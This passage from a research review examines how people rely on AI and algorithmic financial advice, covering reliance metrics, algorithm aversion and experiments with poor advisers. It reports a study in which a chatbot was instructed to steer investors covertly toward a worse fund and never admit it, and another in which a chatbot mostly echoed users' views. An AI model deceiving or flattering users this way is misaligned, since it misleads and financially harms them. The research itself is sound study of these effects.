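Averages can also mislead. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who ignores 70% of recommendations and fully adopts the other 30% has an average weight on advice of 0.3, even though they never compromise between the advice and their own judgement. That person might be picking out the best 30% or choosing at random. Researchers can only tell whether people compromise by looking at individual answers. In the paper's experiment, 89 people estimated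 the mix of colours in a moving image with a machine's help, and most did compromise.

Chatbot advice often comes as prose, so there is no numerical distance between the advice and a person's answer to measure. Researchers can instead score how closely the person's final text resembles the advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote plans and could ask an AI for help. When they asked, 53% of their final plans were more than 80% similar to the AI's version, compared with 5% when they declined help. The comparison is needed because two people can write similar plans independently.

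### Yes-or-no choices

Many financial decisions have no middle ground. A client either buys a fund or doesn't, so the weight on advice can only be 0 or 1. For these choices, researchers count how often people switch to the advice. They look only at cases where the first answer and the advice differ, because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) notes, agreement from the start reveals little about reliance. Two rates then describe the client's behaviour:

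*Sound advice followed = switches to correct advice ÷ all cases where the client was wrong and the advice was right*

*Unsound advice followed = switches to incorrect advice ÷ all cases where the client was right and the advice was wrong*

A client who relies on advice too little follows a low share of sound advice, and one who relies on it too much follows a high share of unsound advice. Subtracting the unsound share from the sound share shows how well the client tells the two apart. For someone who follows 80% of sound advice and 70% of unsound advice, the difference is only 10 percentage points. For someone who decides by tossing a coin, it is about zero.

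In about 10 of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers instead counted any wrong final answer that matched the AI's wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the participant had given the same answer before seeing the advice. This can exaggerate over-reliance, because the advice may not have caused those mistakes.

Researchers also need both rates to judge a safeguard. A warning that makes people reject more advice of every kind will lower the rate at which they follow unsound advice and look like a success, even if it made them reject more good advice than bad.

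### When following everything is the best policy

Imagine a series of decisions with two options each, one of them right. An adviser picks the right option 75% of the time and a client picks it 60% of the time, independently of each other. In 100 decisions:

- both are right in 45 (0.75 × 0.60);
- only the adviser is right in 30 (0.75 × 0.40);
- only the client is right in 15 (0.25 × 0.60);
- both are wrong in 10 (0.25 × 0.40).

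They disagree in 45 decisions, and the adviser is right in 30 of those, or two thirds. A client who always follows the advice gets 75 decisions right. A client who knew whom to believe in each disagreement would get 90. Nobody could do better by choosing between the two answers, since both are wrong in the remaining 10. For every other client, the score depends on the two rates:

*Right decisions = 60 + (30 × share of sound advice followed) − (15 × share of unsound advice followed)*

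| How the client handles disagreements | Sound advice followed | Unsound advice followed | Difference | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 60 |
| Follows two thirds, at random | 67% | 67% | 0 points | 70 |
| Follows most advice, with little discernment | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 73.5 |
| Sceptical, with some discernment | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 73.5 |
| Always follows | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 75 |
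| Follows most advice, with good discernment | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 82.5 |
| Always knows whom to believe | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 90 |

The client who always follows the advice makes 15 mistakes they would have avoided alone, but following it less often would not help unless they can tell those 15 cases from the other 30. A high rate of following advice therefore does not by itself show that someone relies on it too much.

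The sceptical client is much better at telling good advice from bad, yet does slightly worse than the client who never questions the adviser, because they avoid 13.5 of the adviser's mistakes but reject 15 correct recommendations. Rejecting some advice is better than always following it only if more than half of the rejected recommendations are wrong.

The same condition applies to a professional who reviews software's recommendations before they reach a client. The professional adds value only by telling good recommendations from bad ones. If the professional has these success rates and overrides the software at random when they disagree, every three overrides will on average correct one mistake and introduce two.

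Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this point into a method by comparing each participant with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the participant's shortfall into the part that comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the part that comes from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Suppose the client in the example has enough information to get all 90 right. The ideal client would follow the adviser in 30 of the 45 disagreements. A client who also follows in 30 but picks them at random scores 70, so the whole 20-point shortfall is discrimination loss, which telling the client to trust the adviser more or less would not address.

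Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the gap between their performance and the ideal came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

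In another experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker could hardly have improved on it. These results depend on an estimate of how well an ideal decision-maker could do. The main estimate is probably too high, because it is based on the same data it is used to evaluate, but a more conservative estimate led to the same conclusions.

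### The Ontario experiment

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) reports an experiment that tested sound and unsound investment advice. The commission, which regulates Ontario's investment markets, ran it with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural research to public policy. Across two waves, 7,771 Canadian adults decided how to divide an imaginary $20,000 between shares, bonds and similar investments, and cash that earned no interest. About 60% were investors in real life.

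Participants first answered three questions about their age, their attitude to risk and when they would need the money. They were then classified as growth, balanced or conservative investors based on their answers. Most then received a recommendation from a fictional firm. It came from a human called Alex, an AI tool called Kai, or Alex using an AI tool, which the researchers called the blended source. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was sound or clearly unsuitable for that type of investor. Sound advice for a conservative investor, for instance, was 20% shares, 75% bonds and 5% cash. The researchers measured how far each person's choice was from the recommendation by squaring the difference for each of the three assets and adding the results.

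In the first wave, people who received unsound advice ended up 14.5% closer to the advice they were given than people who received sound advice did. Taken at face value, this would mean that investors preferred bad advice.

The researchers suspected that participants seemed to follow the unsound advice only because its cash allocation matched what they already wanted. All the unsound portfolios in this wave contained 20% cash, far above the industry norm, while the sound ones contained 5%. Participants put about 20% into cash whatever the recommendation.

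About three months later, the researchers ran a second wave to test this. They lowered the cash in the unsound portfolios to 5% and made the split between shares and bonds unsuitable instead. They also added a control group whose members learned their investor type but received no recommendation. This group put about 20% into cash too, which confirmed the suspicion. Unadvised growth investors chose 57% shares, 27% bonds and 16% cash, close to the 50%, 30% and 20% in the first wave's unsound advice.

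With the new portfolios, people who received sound advice were 74% closer to their recommendation than people who received unsound advice. Much of this gap would have appeared without any advice, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that investors can tell sound advice from unsound. On the study's measure, the average portfolio of growth investors who received no advice is 794 units from the sound recommendation (23² + 12² + 11²) and 4,694 from the unsound one (42² + 53² + 11²), which makes it 83% closer to the sound one. The same calculation gives 70% for balanced investors and 19% for conservative ones.

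A better test is how far the advice moved people from what the control group chose. These are the average percentages in shares:

| Investor type | Chosen without advice | Sound advice | Chosen after sound advice | Unsound advice | Chosen after unsound advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 57% | 80% | 63% | 15% | 50% |
| Balanced | 41% | 60% | 47% | 20% | 35% |
| Conservative | 35% | 20% | 28% | 75% | 45% |

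Treating the unadvised average as the first answer gives a rough weight on advice for each group. For growth, balanced and conservative investors respectively, the weights are 0.26, 0.32 and 0.47 for sound advice, and 0.17, 0.29 and 0.25 for unsound advice. Participants gave sound advice somewhat more weight, but they did not dismiss unsound advice. Unsound advice moved their holdings at least as much (6 to 10 percentage points, compared with 6 or 7 for sound advice) because it was mostly further from what they would have chosen. Conservative investors who received unsound advice put an extra $2,000 of their $20,000 into shares, although conservative investors without advice already held more than the sound recommendation.

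These weights come from group averages, so it is unclear whether everyone moved a little toward the advice or a few people moved all the way. Also, the groups that received sound advice took part in the first wave, three months before the control group, although the researchers report that the samples were similar and markets were calm in between. The lower weight on unsound advice may not reflect good judgment, because in some earlier experiments that Love and colleagues describe, people gave less weight to any advice far from their own answer. Other experiments found no such effect or the opposite.

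The source of the advice mattered less than its content. People who received blended advice ended up 8.9% closer to it than people advised by a human alone, which the researchers equate to $404 of the $20,000. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.037), because the researchers had lowered the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.0125 to allow for making four comparisons. The differences between AI and human advice, and between AI and blended advice, were smaller and also not significant. People were not significantly better at spotting unsound advice from one source than from another.

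### Why stated trust is a weak substitute

The Ontario researchers also asked participants how much they trusted the recommendation. Trust was moderately high in every group, and the largest difference, between sound human advice and unsound AI advice, was only 2.8%. Participants trusted unsound human advice about as much as sound human advice. The trust ratings alone would therefore be almost useless for identifying which groups received unsound advice or how it affected their portfolios.

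Other studies have found similarly weak links between trust and behaviour. In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues, 2021), 103 Americans played investment games for real money, deciding in each round whether to invest in a fund. Humans managed half of the funds and algorithms the other half, with almost identical returns. People who said they would trust a computer to invest in the stock market chose the algorithms' funds relatively more often, but the correlation was only 0.22, so stated trust accounted for about 5% of the variation between people. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed research on automation more broadly and also found a low average correlation.

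Reliance on AI advice also depends on the alternatives. In the experiment on AI-written plans, people who were confident in their own planning used less of the AI's advice. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence, especially in mathematics, but relied on it heavily, partly because they found it socially easier to approach than a human expert.

Pooling different groups can also create a misleading correlation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, participants who trusted the AI more agreed with it more, with a correlation of 0.43 across the whole sample. But when participants were grouped by the type of explanation they saw, the correlation was negative in all three groups, though in one it could easily have been due to chance.

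Asking people whether they intend to follow advice is also a weak way to measure whether they rely on it too much or too little. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, showed 285 US adults financial advice for fictional people and asked whether they would trust it and feel comfortable following it. Trust was the strongest predictor of intended reliance, and a model that combined trust with participants' other ratings and details of the advice explained 83% of the variation. The question about intentions therefore added little to the question about trust. Every version of the advice for a given situation contained the same underlying recommendation, so the answers could not show whether people would have rejected a bad one.

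Reports of past behaviour have a similar weakness. More than 90% of the Ontario participants who had consulted AI about money said its output had informed their financial decisions at least moderately, but they may not know what they would have decided without it.

People can trust an adviser much more without any detectable change in their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot almost a full standard deviation more trustworthy than the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking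 to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The data do not rule out a modest effect of the chatbot compared with no advice.

The conversations may explain why the ratings and the donations diverged. When the researchers asked the chatbot directly how to divide the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70 when it named a figure, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also endorsed the person's existing inclination in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People may have trusted the chatbot partly because it agreed with them, and such advice gives people little reason to change their plans. Since a donation has no correct amount, the experiment cannot show whether anyone who disregarded the advice made a mistake.

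## When people ignore good advice

In the clearest tests of under-reliance, researchers pay participants for their results and offer them help of known quality. Researchers had run most of the detailed experiments on robo-advice by 2022, before chatbots were common. Those experiments found many refusals of advice, but much less evidence that people dislike algorithms as such.

### A robo-adviser that always chose best

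*Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment from April 2022 in which 160 German students completed four investment tasks. In each task, the students could choose a small portfolio of two companies' shares themselves or leave the choice to a robo-adviser. They knew the possible dividends, the probabilities and how the dividends moved together. Their pay was the portfolio's dividends divided by the variance, so steadier portfolios paid more.

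In the first task, students picked two shares. Each company's shares paid either 8 units or nothing, with equal probability and independently of the other company's shares.

*Two shares in one company: expected pay = 8 ÷ 64 = 0.125*

*One share in each: expected pay = 8 ÷ 32 = 0.25*

Diversifying doubled the expected pay. In the last two tasks, the dividends always rose and fell together, so diversifying didn't help and the best choice was to buy only the steadier share.

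The robo-adviser always picked the portfolio with the highest expected payment, and students had read in the instructions that it made optimal use of all the relevant information. They still declined its help in 382 of 640 decisions, or 60%. The 53 students who never used it had an expected payment of €6.36, about 22% less than the €8.13 for the 34 who always did.

Students who declined the advice still found the best portfolio themselves in 137 cases, so those refusals did no harm. The other 245 refusals, 38% of all decisions, led to a worse portfolio. This 38% is a better measure of under-reliance than the overall refusal rate of 60%.

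The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether the students distrusted an algorithm or wanted to make their own choices.

### When the alternative is a human fund manager

In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) removed the option of investing alone. In each of 12 sessions at the University of Mannheim, the student with the best score on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became the fund manager. The others tied their pay to either the manager or an algorithm over ten rounds of six investments each, and could switch between rounds.

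For each investment, the manager and the algorithm separately chose between a bond that paid €3 and a stock that paid €5 or €1. In each round the stock was either good, with a 70% chance of paying €5, or bad, with a 30% chance, and nobody knew which. After every result, the algorithm updated the probability that the stock was good and bought whichever option had the higher expected payoff.

Germann and Merkle found no sign of aversion to algorithms. When fees were equal, 56% of participants initially chose the algorithm over the manager, and the average over all ten rounds was 52%. Price mattered far more than whether the manager or the algorithm did the investing. In the first round, only 13% would pay €1 more for the manager, and only 15% would pay €1 more for the algorithm.

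The algorithm earned an average of €0.58 more per round, so participants who chose the manager at equal fees usually gave up some money. The difference was small and hard to see, so they could have made that mistake without disliking algorithms.

The contrast with the German robo-adviser experiment fits what Logg and colleagues found in their forecasting tasks, where participants favored an algorithm less when the alternative was their own judgment. A do-it-yourself investor may therefore resist a robo-adviser that someone already looking for a fund manager would accept.

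### Seeing the algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues proposed that people lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it err. This cannot explain the refusals in Filiz and colleagues' experiment, because students learned the results only after the fourth task.

Germann and Merkle tested the idea directly. The algorithm picked the lower-paying investment about 2.5 times in six, mostly through bad luck. When fees were equal, the share of participants who chose the algorithm fell from 56% to 44% by the fourth and fifth rounds, then rose to 63% in the last two. Participants reacted somewhat more strongly when the algorithm fell behind the manager than when it pulled ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were also no quicker to leave the algorithm after it made errors than to leave the manager after the manager did.

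Participants' main difficulty was separating skill from luck. The researchers split each result into the part that came from sound decisions and the part that came from chance. Participants responded to luck in the previous round, while skill had no detectable effect. Investors who judge this way will abandon a good advisor after a run of bad results, whether the advisor is an algorithm or a human.

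People may also be more patient with an algorithm if they expect it to improve. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five paid studies with 1,167 participants, in which people made more use of algorithms labeled "learning".

### Losing control

Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, gave people much longer to get used to an algorithm. In the summer of 2020, 409 participants, mostly students at the University of Pisa, traded three fictitious shares three times a day for three weeks. They spent one week trading alone and another with an algorithm that took over every second round, then chose between the two for the third week.

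A share that had just risen was likely to rise again, so the best strategy was usually to keep winners and sell losers, the opposite of the disposition effect. Some participants had an active algorithm that calculated whether each share was more likely to rise or fall and traded accordingly. Others had a passive algorithm that made no trades during its rounds. About half of each group could override the algorithm's decisions, which otherwise took effect ("default implementation").

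The researchers scored trading from −1, for doing the opposite of the best strategy, to 1, for following it perfectly. The scores below are for participants who traded alone or with an algorithm in the first week. The last column covers only participants who had used the algorithm in the week before they chose.

| Algorithm | Trading score | Adopted it, all participants | Adopted it, recent users |
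|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – | – |
| Passive, no override | 0.13 | 27% | 19% |
| Passive, with override | 0.17 | 37% | 32% |
| Active, no override | 0.55 | 40% | 41% |
| Active, with override | 0.32 | 43% | 50% |

Every version improved trading, but only 37% of participants kept their algorithm for the third week. Of those who declined, 40% said their main reason was that they liked to keep control, a quarter said they believed the algorithm reduced their performance, and 18% said trading was fun. These explanations came after the choice, so they may partly be justifications for it.

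The option to override had a modest effect on adoption. Across both algorithms, 40% of participants with the option adopted, compared with 33% of those without it. Gaudeul and Giannetti's earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors* (2021), found that this difference was not statistically significant. The 2023 analysis separated participants by whether they had used the algorithm before or after trading alone. It found a significant increase of about 11 percentage points among those who had used the algorithm most recently, but only about 3 points among those who had used it first and then traded alone.

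Participants also used the override option badly. In the first week, they overrode 22% of the active algorithm's decisions but only 12% of the passive algorithm's, although only the active algorithm's decisions were worth keeping.

Gaudeul and Giannetti recommend allowing overrides because more people then adopt the algorithm and still trade better than they would alone. Judging by their figures, however, overrides may reduce the average gain from the active algorithm. Without overrides, it raised the trading score by about 0.54 and 40% of participants adopted it, for an average gain of 0.21 across everyone offered it. With overrides, the gain was 0.30 and adoption was 43%, for an average of 0.13. About 70% of participants would have had to adopt the version with overrides to match the average gain without them. This comparison is rough, because people who choose an algorithm may override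 it less than people who had no choice about using it.

### Advice that asks for a change

People may also refuse advice because it requires them to act. Filiz and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Alemanni and colleagues, who found that people were less willing to follow a robo-adviser when it suggested changing their portfolio. When it suggested keeping the portfolio, they were about as willing to follow it as they were to follow a human adviser. This pattern would be costly outside the laboratory, because the clients with the worst portfolios have the most to change.

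The Pisa experiment partly supports this explanation. Recent users preferred the active algorithm to the passive one, by about 45% to 25%. Gaudeul and Giannetti had expected the opposite, since the passive algorithm would make fewer trades that participants disagreed with.

However, participants whose habits clashed most with the algorithm were somewhat less likely to adopt it. In the quarter of participants with the strongest disposition effect, 32% adopted it, compared with 41% in the quarter with the weakest. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found this link only among people who had traded alone in the week before choosing. People seem willing to let software trade for them, but may be less willing when it trades against their instincts.

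### Confidence in one's own skill

The Pisa participants who were more successful when trading alone were less willing to accept help. Among the least successful quarter, who made the right call 43% of the time on average, 46% adopted the algorithm. Among the most successful quarter, who were right 59% of the time, 31% did.

Much of the success in a good week was luck. The best strategy would have been right in about 55% of decisions, and its opposite in about 45%. Over a week of about 60 independent decisions, chance alone would typically move a person's success rate by 6 percentage points. One good week is therefore weak evidence of skill, but participants appear to have treated it as a reason to continue without the AI's advice.

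Evidence for a more general overconfidence is weaker. In the 2021 analysis, the 19% of participants who believed they had beaten the average were no more or less likely to adopt an algorithm. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) quotes the researcher Verdickt, who suggests that men's overconfidence may explain why they are more sceptical of AI forecasts. Men in the Mannheim experiment were also less likely to choose the algorithm at first, but the alternative was to rely on another student's skill, so confidence in their own ability cannot directly explain their choice.

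The German robo-adviser experiment contains a clearer sign of misplaced confidence. Students sought help slightly less often in the later tasks, when they needed it more. They delegated 43% of decisions in the first two tasks and 38% in the last two, while the proportion who found the best portfolio when choosing for themselves fell from 45% to 28%.

### Experience

Experience with a better algorithm can persuade people to use it, but slowly. In Mannheim it took most of the ten rounds for a clear majority to choose the algorithm. In Pisa, 68% of participants earned more in their week with the algorithm than in their week alone, but they were no more likely than the others to adopt it. Participants did respond to how often the algorithm's individual decisions turned out well. Adoption was 25% among participants whose algorithm had the lowest success rates and over 40% among those whose algorithm's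 success rate was in the top half.

Investing experience may make people less willing to rely on algorithms. Participants in Mannheim who had already invested in stocks were less likely to choose the algorithm initially, and the professional forecasters in Logg and colleagues' research also gave less weight to algorithmic advice. By contrast, the University of Auckland reports that investors who understood AI better were more likely to trust its predictions. Knowing about markets and knowing about AI may therefore have opposite effects, although none of these studies assigned people their experience at random.

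### When refusing is sensible

The students who refused the optimal robo-adviser had a description of its quality in front of them. Real clients usually have only the provider's claims, and must allow for the possibility that the advice is poor or serves someone else. Suppose a recommendation would gain a client $100 if it is sound, but cost them $150 if the provider has tilted it towards its own products. If *p* is the probability that it is sound, the expected gain from paying for it and following it is:

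*Expected gain = 100p − 150(1 − p) − fee*

With no fee, the client should follow the advice only if *p* is above 60%. A $20 fee raises the threshold to 68%. A client who reasonably puts *p* at 50% is right to refuse, even if the advice later proves sound.

People can worry too little about the interests of an AI adviser's provider. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two index funds, one of which was dominated by the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest.

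People can also be right to refuse honest advice when it isn't worth its price. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), 311 students in Osaka forecast share prices 30 days ahead. A forecast earned 20 points, minus one for each percentage point of error. The students then bid for advice before forecasting the same prices again. Depending on their group, they could buy a machine-learning algorithm's forecasts, the average forecasts of professional analysts, or those of fellow students. For each forecast, a computer drew a random price between 0.1 and 10 points, and students who had bid at least that much paid the price and saw the advice. Under this method, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the advice seems worth.

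| Source of advice | Average bid | Highest bid that would have avoided an average loss | Average change in earnings for buyers, after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 5.0 points | 0 | −3.1 points |
| Analysts | 4.2 points | 1.9 points | −2.2 points |
| Students | 3.0 points | 1.1 points | −1.4 points |

Students who bought the algorithm's advice moved their forecasts about 80% of the way towards it, but those forecasts improved by less than 0.1 points on average. Forecasts that students revised without the advice improved by 0.5 points. The best bid for the advice was therefore zero, but only about 6% of students bid that. A researcher who counted refusals as algorithm aversion would have misclassified the students who judged the advice correctly.

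### Whether aversion has survived chatbots

Most people were unfamiliar with investment algorithms when many of the older studies took place. In a 2019 survey of 2,061 German adults, Germann and Merkle found that 29% had heard of them. Chatbots are much more familiar, and a substantial minority of adults now consult AI about money.

Many people prefer a human when they rate or choose an adviser. Participants in recent research consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* describes experiments in which people preferred investment advice from their partner, mainly because they felt their partner cared about their financial well-being. This preference may reflect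 attachment to a loved one more than an objection to algorithms.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment in which customers of a large European savings bank received advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker together. Hanaki and colleagues report that customers were more likely to follow the joint advice, particularly for high-risk investments.

People respond more favorably to chatbots when judging advice than when choosing an adviser. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) ran three paid experiments in which 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most picked the professional.

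Merkle's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. If so, the remaining aversion does harm mainly by discouraging people from asking AI for advice. An experiment that gives everyone the advice would miss this effect, while a survey about preferred advisers would overstate how often people reject a chatbot's advice.

Merkle also found that participants' preference for ChatGPT's advice weakened when they saw investment results along the way, because the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. This resembles how people in Mannheim confused luck with skill. It suggests that familiarity with chatbots will not by itself stop people from dropping good advice after a bad month.

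## When people follow bad advice

In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024) reviewed the research on algorithm aversion and found no study of how much people rely on an algorithm that performs worse than they do. They ran one themselves, and later researchers have tested chatbots designed to give bad advice.

### A poor algorithm in Osaka

In December 2020, 288 students at Osaka University forecast share prices online. They saw graphs that each showed 12 months of prices for an unnamed American company, and forecast the price 30 days after the last one shown. In each of two rounds, they made forecasts for a new set of ten graphs alone, then saw an algorithm's forecast for each graph and gave a final answer. In one round they had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's, and in the other they could enter any number.

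The researchers gave about half the students a good algorithm and told them its forecasts were off by 4.9% on average. The rest got a poor one and were told it was off by 18.4%. Some students in each half started forecasting straight away. Others first practised on ten graphs and saw how accurate their own forecasts were, and some of them also saw how accurate the algorithm was on the same graphs.

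One final forecast, drawn at random, determined each student's bonus. It earned 200 points, minus 10 for every percentage point of error, and each point was worth 6 yen. Students with the poor algorithm who saw only their own practice results had been off by 8.1% on average, so they could work out that a typical forecast of their own would earn about 714 yen and one from the algorithm about 96 yen.

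The table gives the average weight on advice. In the round where students had to choose, this is the share of graphs for which they picked the algorithm's forecast.

| What students knew | Good algorithm, had to choose | Good algorithm, any number | Poor algorithm, had to choose | Poor algorithm, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's stated accuracy | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Also their own practice results | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
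| Also the algorithm's practice results | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Students who had not practised gave the poor algorithm almost as much weight as the good one when they could enter any number. On average, they thought their own forecasts were slightly less accurate than the algorithm's, whichever algorithm they had. This is understandable, because someone who has never tried the task cannot easily tell whether an error of 18.4% is good or bad.

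The students who had practised had less excuse for following bad advice. Those with the poor algorithm who had seen only their own practice results rated themselves as the better forecasters, but still chose the algorithm's forecast for one graph in five. Their average error in that round rose from 6.6% on their first forecasts to 7.8% on their final ones, so they would have done better to ignore the advice. Among students who had also seen the algorithm's practice results, the average error rose from 7.1% to 8.0%. They had some excuse, because the algorithm had been off by only 10.1% on the practice graphs, but their own error on those graphs was lower, at 7.9%.

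Giving some weight to a poor adviser can improve a forecast. If the two errors are independent, the best weight is 8.1² ÷ (8.1² + 18.4²), or 0.16, almost exactly what students gave the poor algorithm when they could enter any number. But errors in forecasting share prices are unlikely to be independent, because an unexpected jump in the price makes everyone's forecast too low. If the correlation between the two errors is 0.44 (8.1 ÷ 18.4) or higher, the best weight is zero. Final forecasts got worse in this round too, so the students may have applied a sensible habit of taking some account of every opinion to a task where it doesn't work. This habit cannot explain the round in which they had to choose, because there they replaced their own forecast entirely.

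Practice also made students rely less on the good algorithm, even though they had just learned it was more accurate than they were. When they had to choose, the weight they gave it fell from 0.62 to 0.48. Getting to know the task seems to have made students favour their own forecasts in general, which helped those with the poor algorithm.

Tse and colleagues asked students to imagine that they were financial advisers and that their company had built the algorithm. This story might have encouraged the students to defer to the algorithm, but repeating the experiment without it produced similar results. The advice was also free, and the researchers suggested that people might refuse to pay for a poor algorithm. The later bidding experiment by Hanaki and colleagues gave this little support. Participants still overpaid in a second version with more frequent and detailed feedback, especially for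 the algorithm's advice.

### A fund that is worse whatever happens

Even a poor algorithm sometimes makes the better forecast, so following it isn't always a mistake. Greubel and colleagues removed this ambiguity by offering a dominated option, one that is never better than an available alternative. In April and May 2026, 2,300 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants, acted as investors. Each received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and chose one amount, *x*, to put into an index fund every period. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

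After fixing *x*, investors chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units for each purchase and 3% of the final value. If *G* is the final value of investing one unit in every period, before the percentage fee, the payouts are:

*Fund A = (x − 2) × 0.91 × G*

*Fund B = (x − 6) × 0.97 × G*

*G* depends only on the index, so it is the same for both funds and does not affect which one pays more. The payouts are equal when 0.91*x* − 1.82 = 0.97*x* − 5.82, which gives *x* ≈ 66.7. Fund A always pays more below that amount, and fund B above it.

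| Amount invested each period | Fund A, as a multiple of *G* | Fund B, as a multiple of *G* | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 | A, by 3.4% |
| 100 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 | B, by 2.2% |

The sums at stake were tiny. *G* averages about 11.1, and 400 units were worth £1, so choosing the wrong fund cost an investor about 4 pence on average if they put in 45 units and about 6 pence if they put in 100. People may follow advice more readily when a few pence are at stake than when their pension is.

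A control group of 300 investors chose without advice. Another 600 first had to exchange at least one message with a chatbot that used GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model. The researchers gave the model the investor's chosen amount and both sets of fees, and told it to steer the investor subtly towards a randomly chosen fund and never admit this. When they asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 cases, so the bad advice came from its instructions, not from an inability to compare the fees.

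A further 600 investors used the same chatbot but believed that their bank provided it. Another 600 chatted with an ordinary participant, and 200 with a participant who reported working as a financial adviser. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund that the researchers had assigned them to promote.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Sound advice followed (estimate) | Unsound advice followed (estimate) |
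|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 65% | 46% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 72% | 45% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 45% | 23% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 51% | 40% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 65.6% bought it, but judging by the control group, 36.3% would have bought it anyway. The last two columns adjust for this. Bad advice lowered the share choosing the better fund by 29.3 points, which is 46% of the 63.7% who would otherwise have chosen it. Good advice raised the share by 23.5 points, or 65% of the 36.3% who would otherwise have chosen the worse fund. These estimates assume that nobody rejected a fund because the chatbot promoted it.

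Investors followed the chatbot's sound advice 19 percentage points more often than its unsound advice. The difference for ordinary participants was similar, at about 22 points. The chatbot influenced people more whether its advice was good or bad, but it did not make it much easier or harder for them to tell which was which.

Because the chatbot promoted each fund at random, its good and bad effects roughly cancelled out. If half of its advice is good, an average of 60.8% of investors choose the better fund, slightly fewer than with no advice. The chatbot would improve choices on average only if it promoted the better fund more than about 55% of the time. An honest version would do so well over 55% of the time, but investors couldn't directly tell which version they had.

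### Investors who did well alone

Bad advice also swayed people who would have chosen well without help. In the control group, 87.7% of investors for whom fund B was better chose it. When the chatbot promoted fund A to such investors, only 48.4% chose B. In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Greubel warned that biased recommendations can mislead even people who would have made excellent decisions on their own.

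Many of these investors may have been less skilled than they looked. In the control group, 72% of those for whom fund B was worse also chose it. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may have just picked the lower percentage fee, a rule that gives the right choice for anyone who invests more than 66.7 units per period. Someone who prefers fund B because 3% is less than 9% would not know how to answer an adviser who points out that the larger purchase fee applies six times.

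The two groups also resisted bad advice about equally well. By the same estimate as before, the chatbot misled 45% of the investors who would have been right to choose fund B and 44% of those who would have been right to choose fund A.

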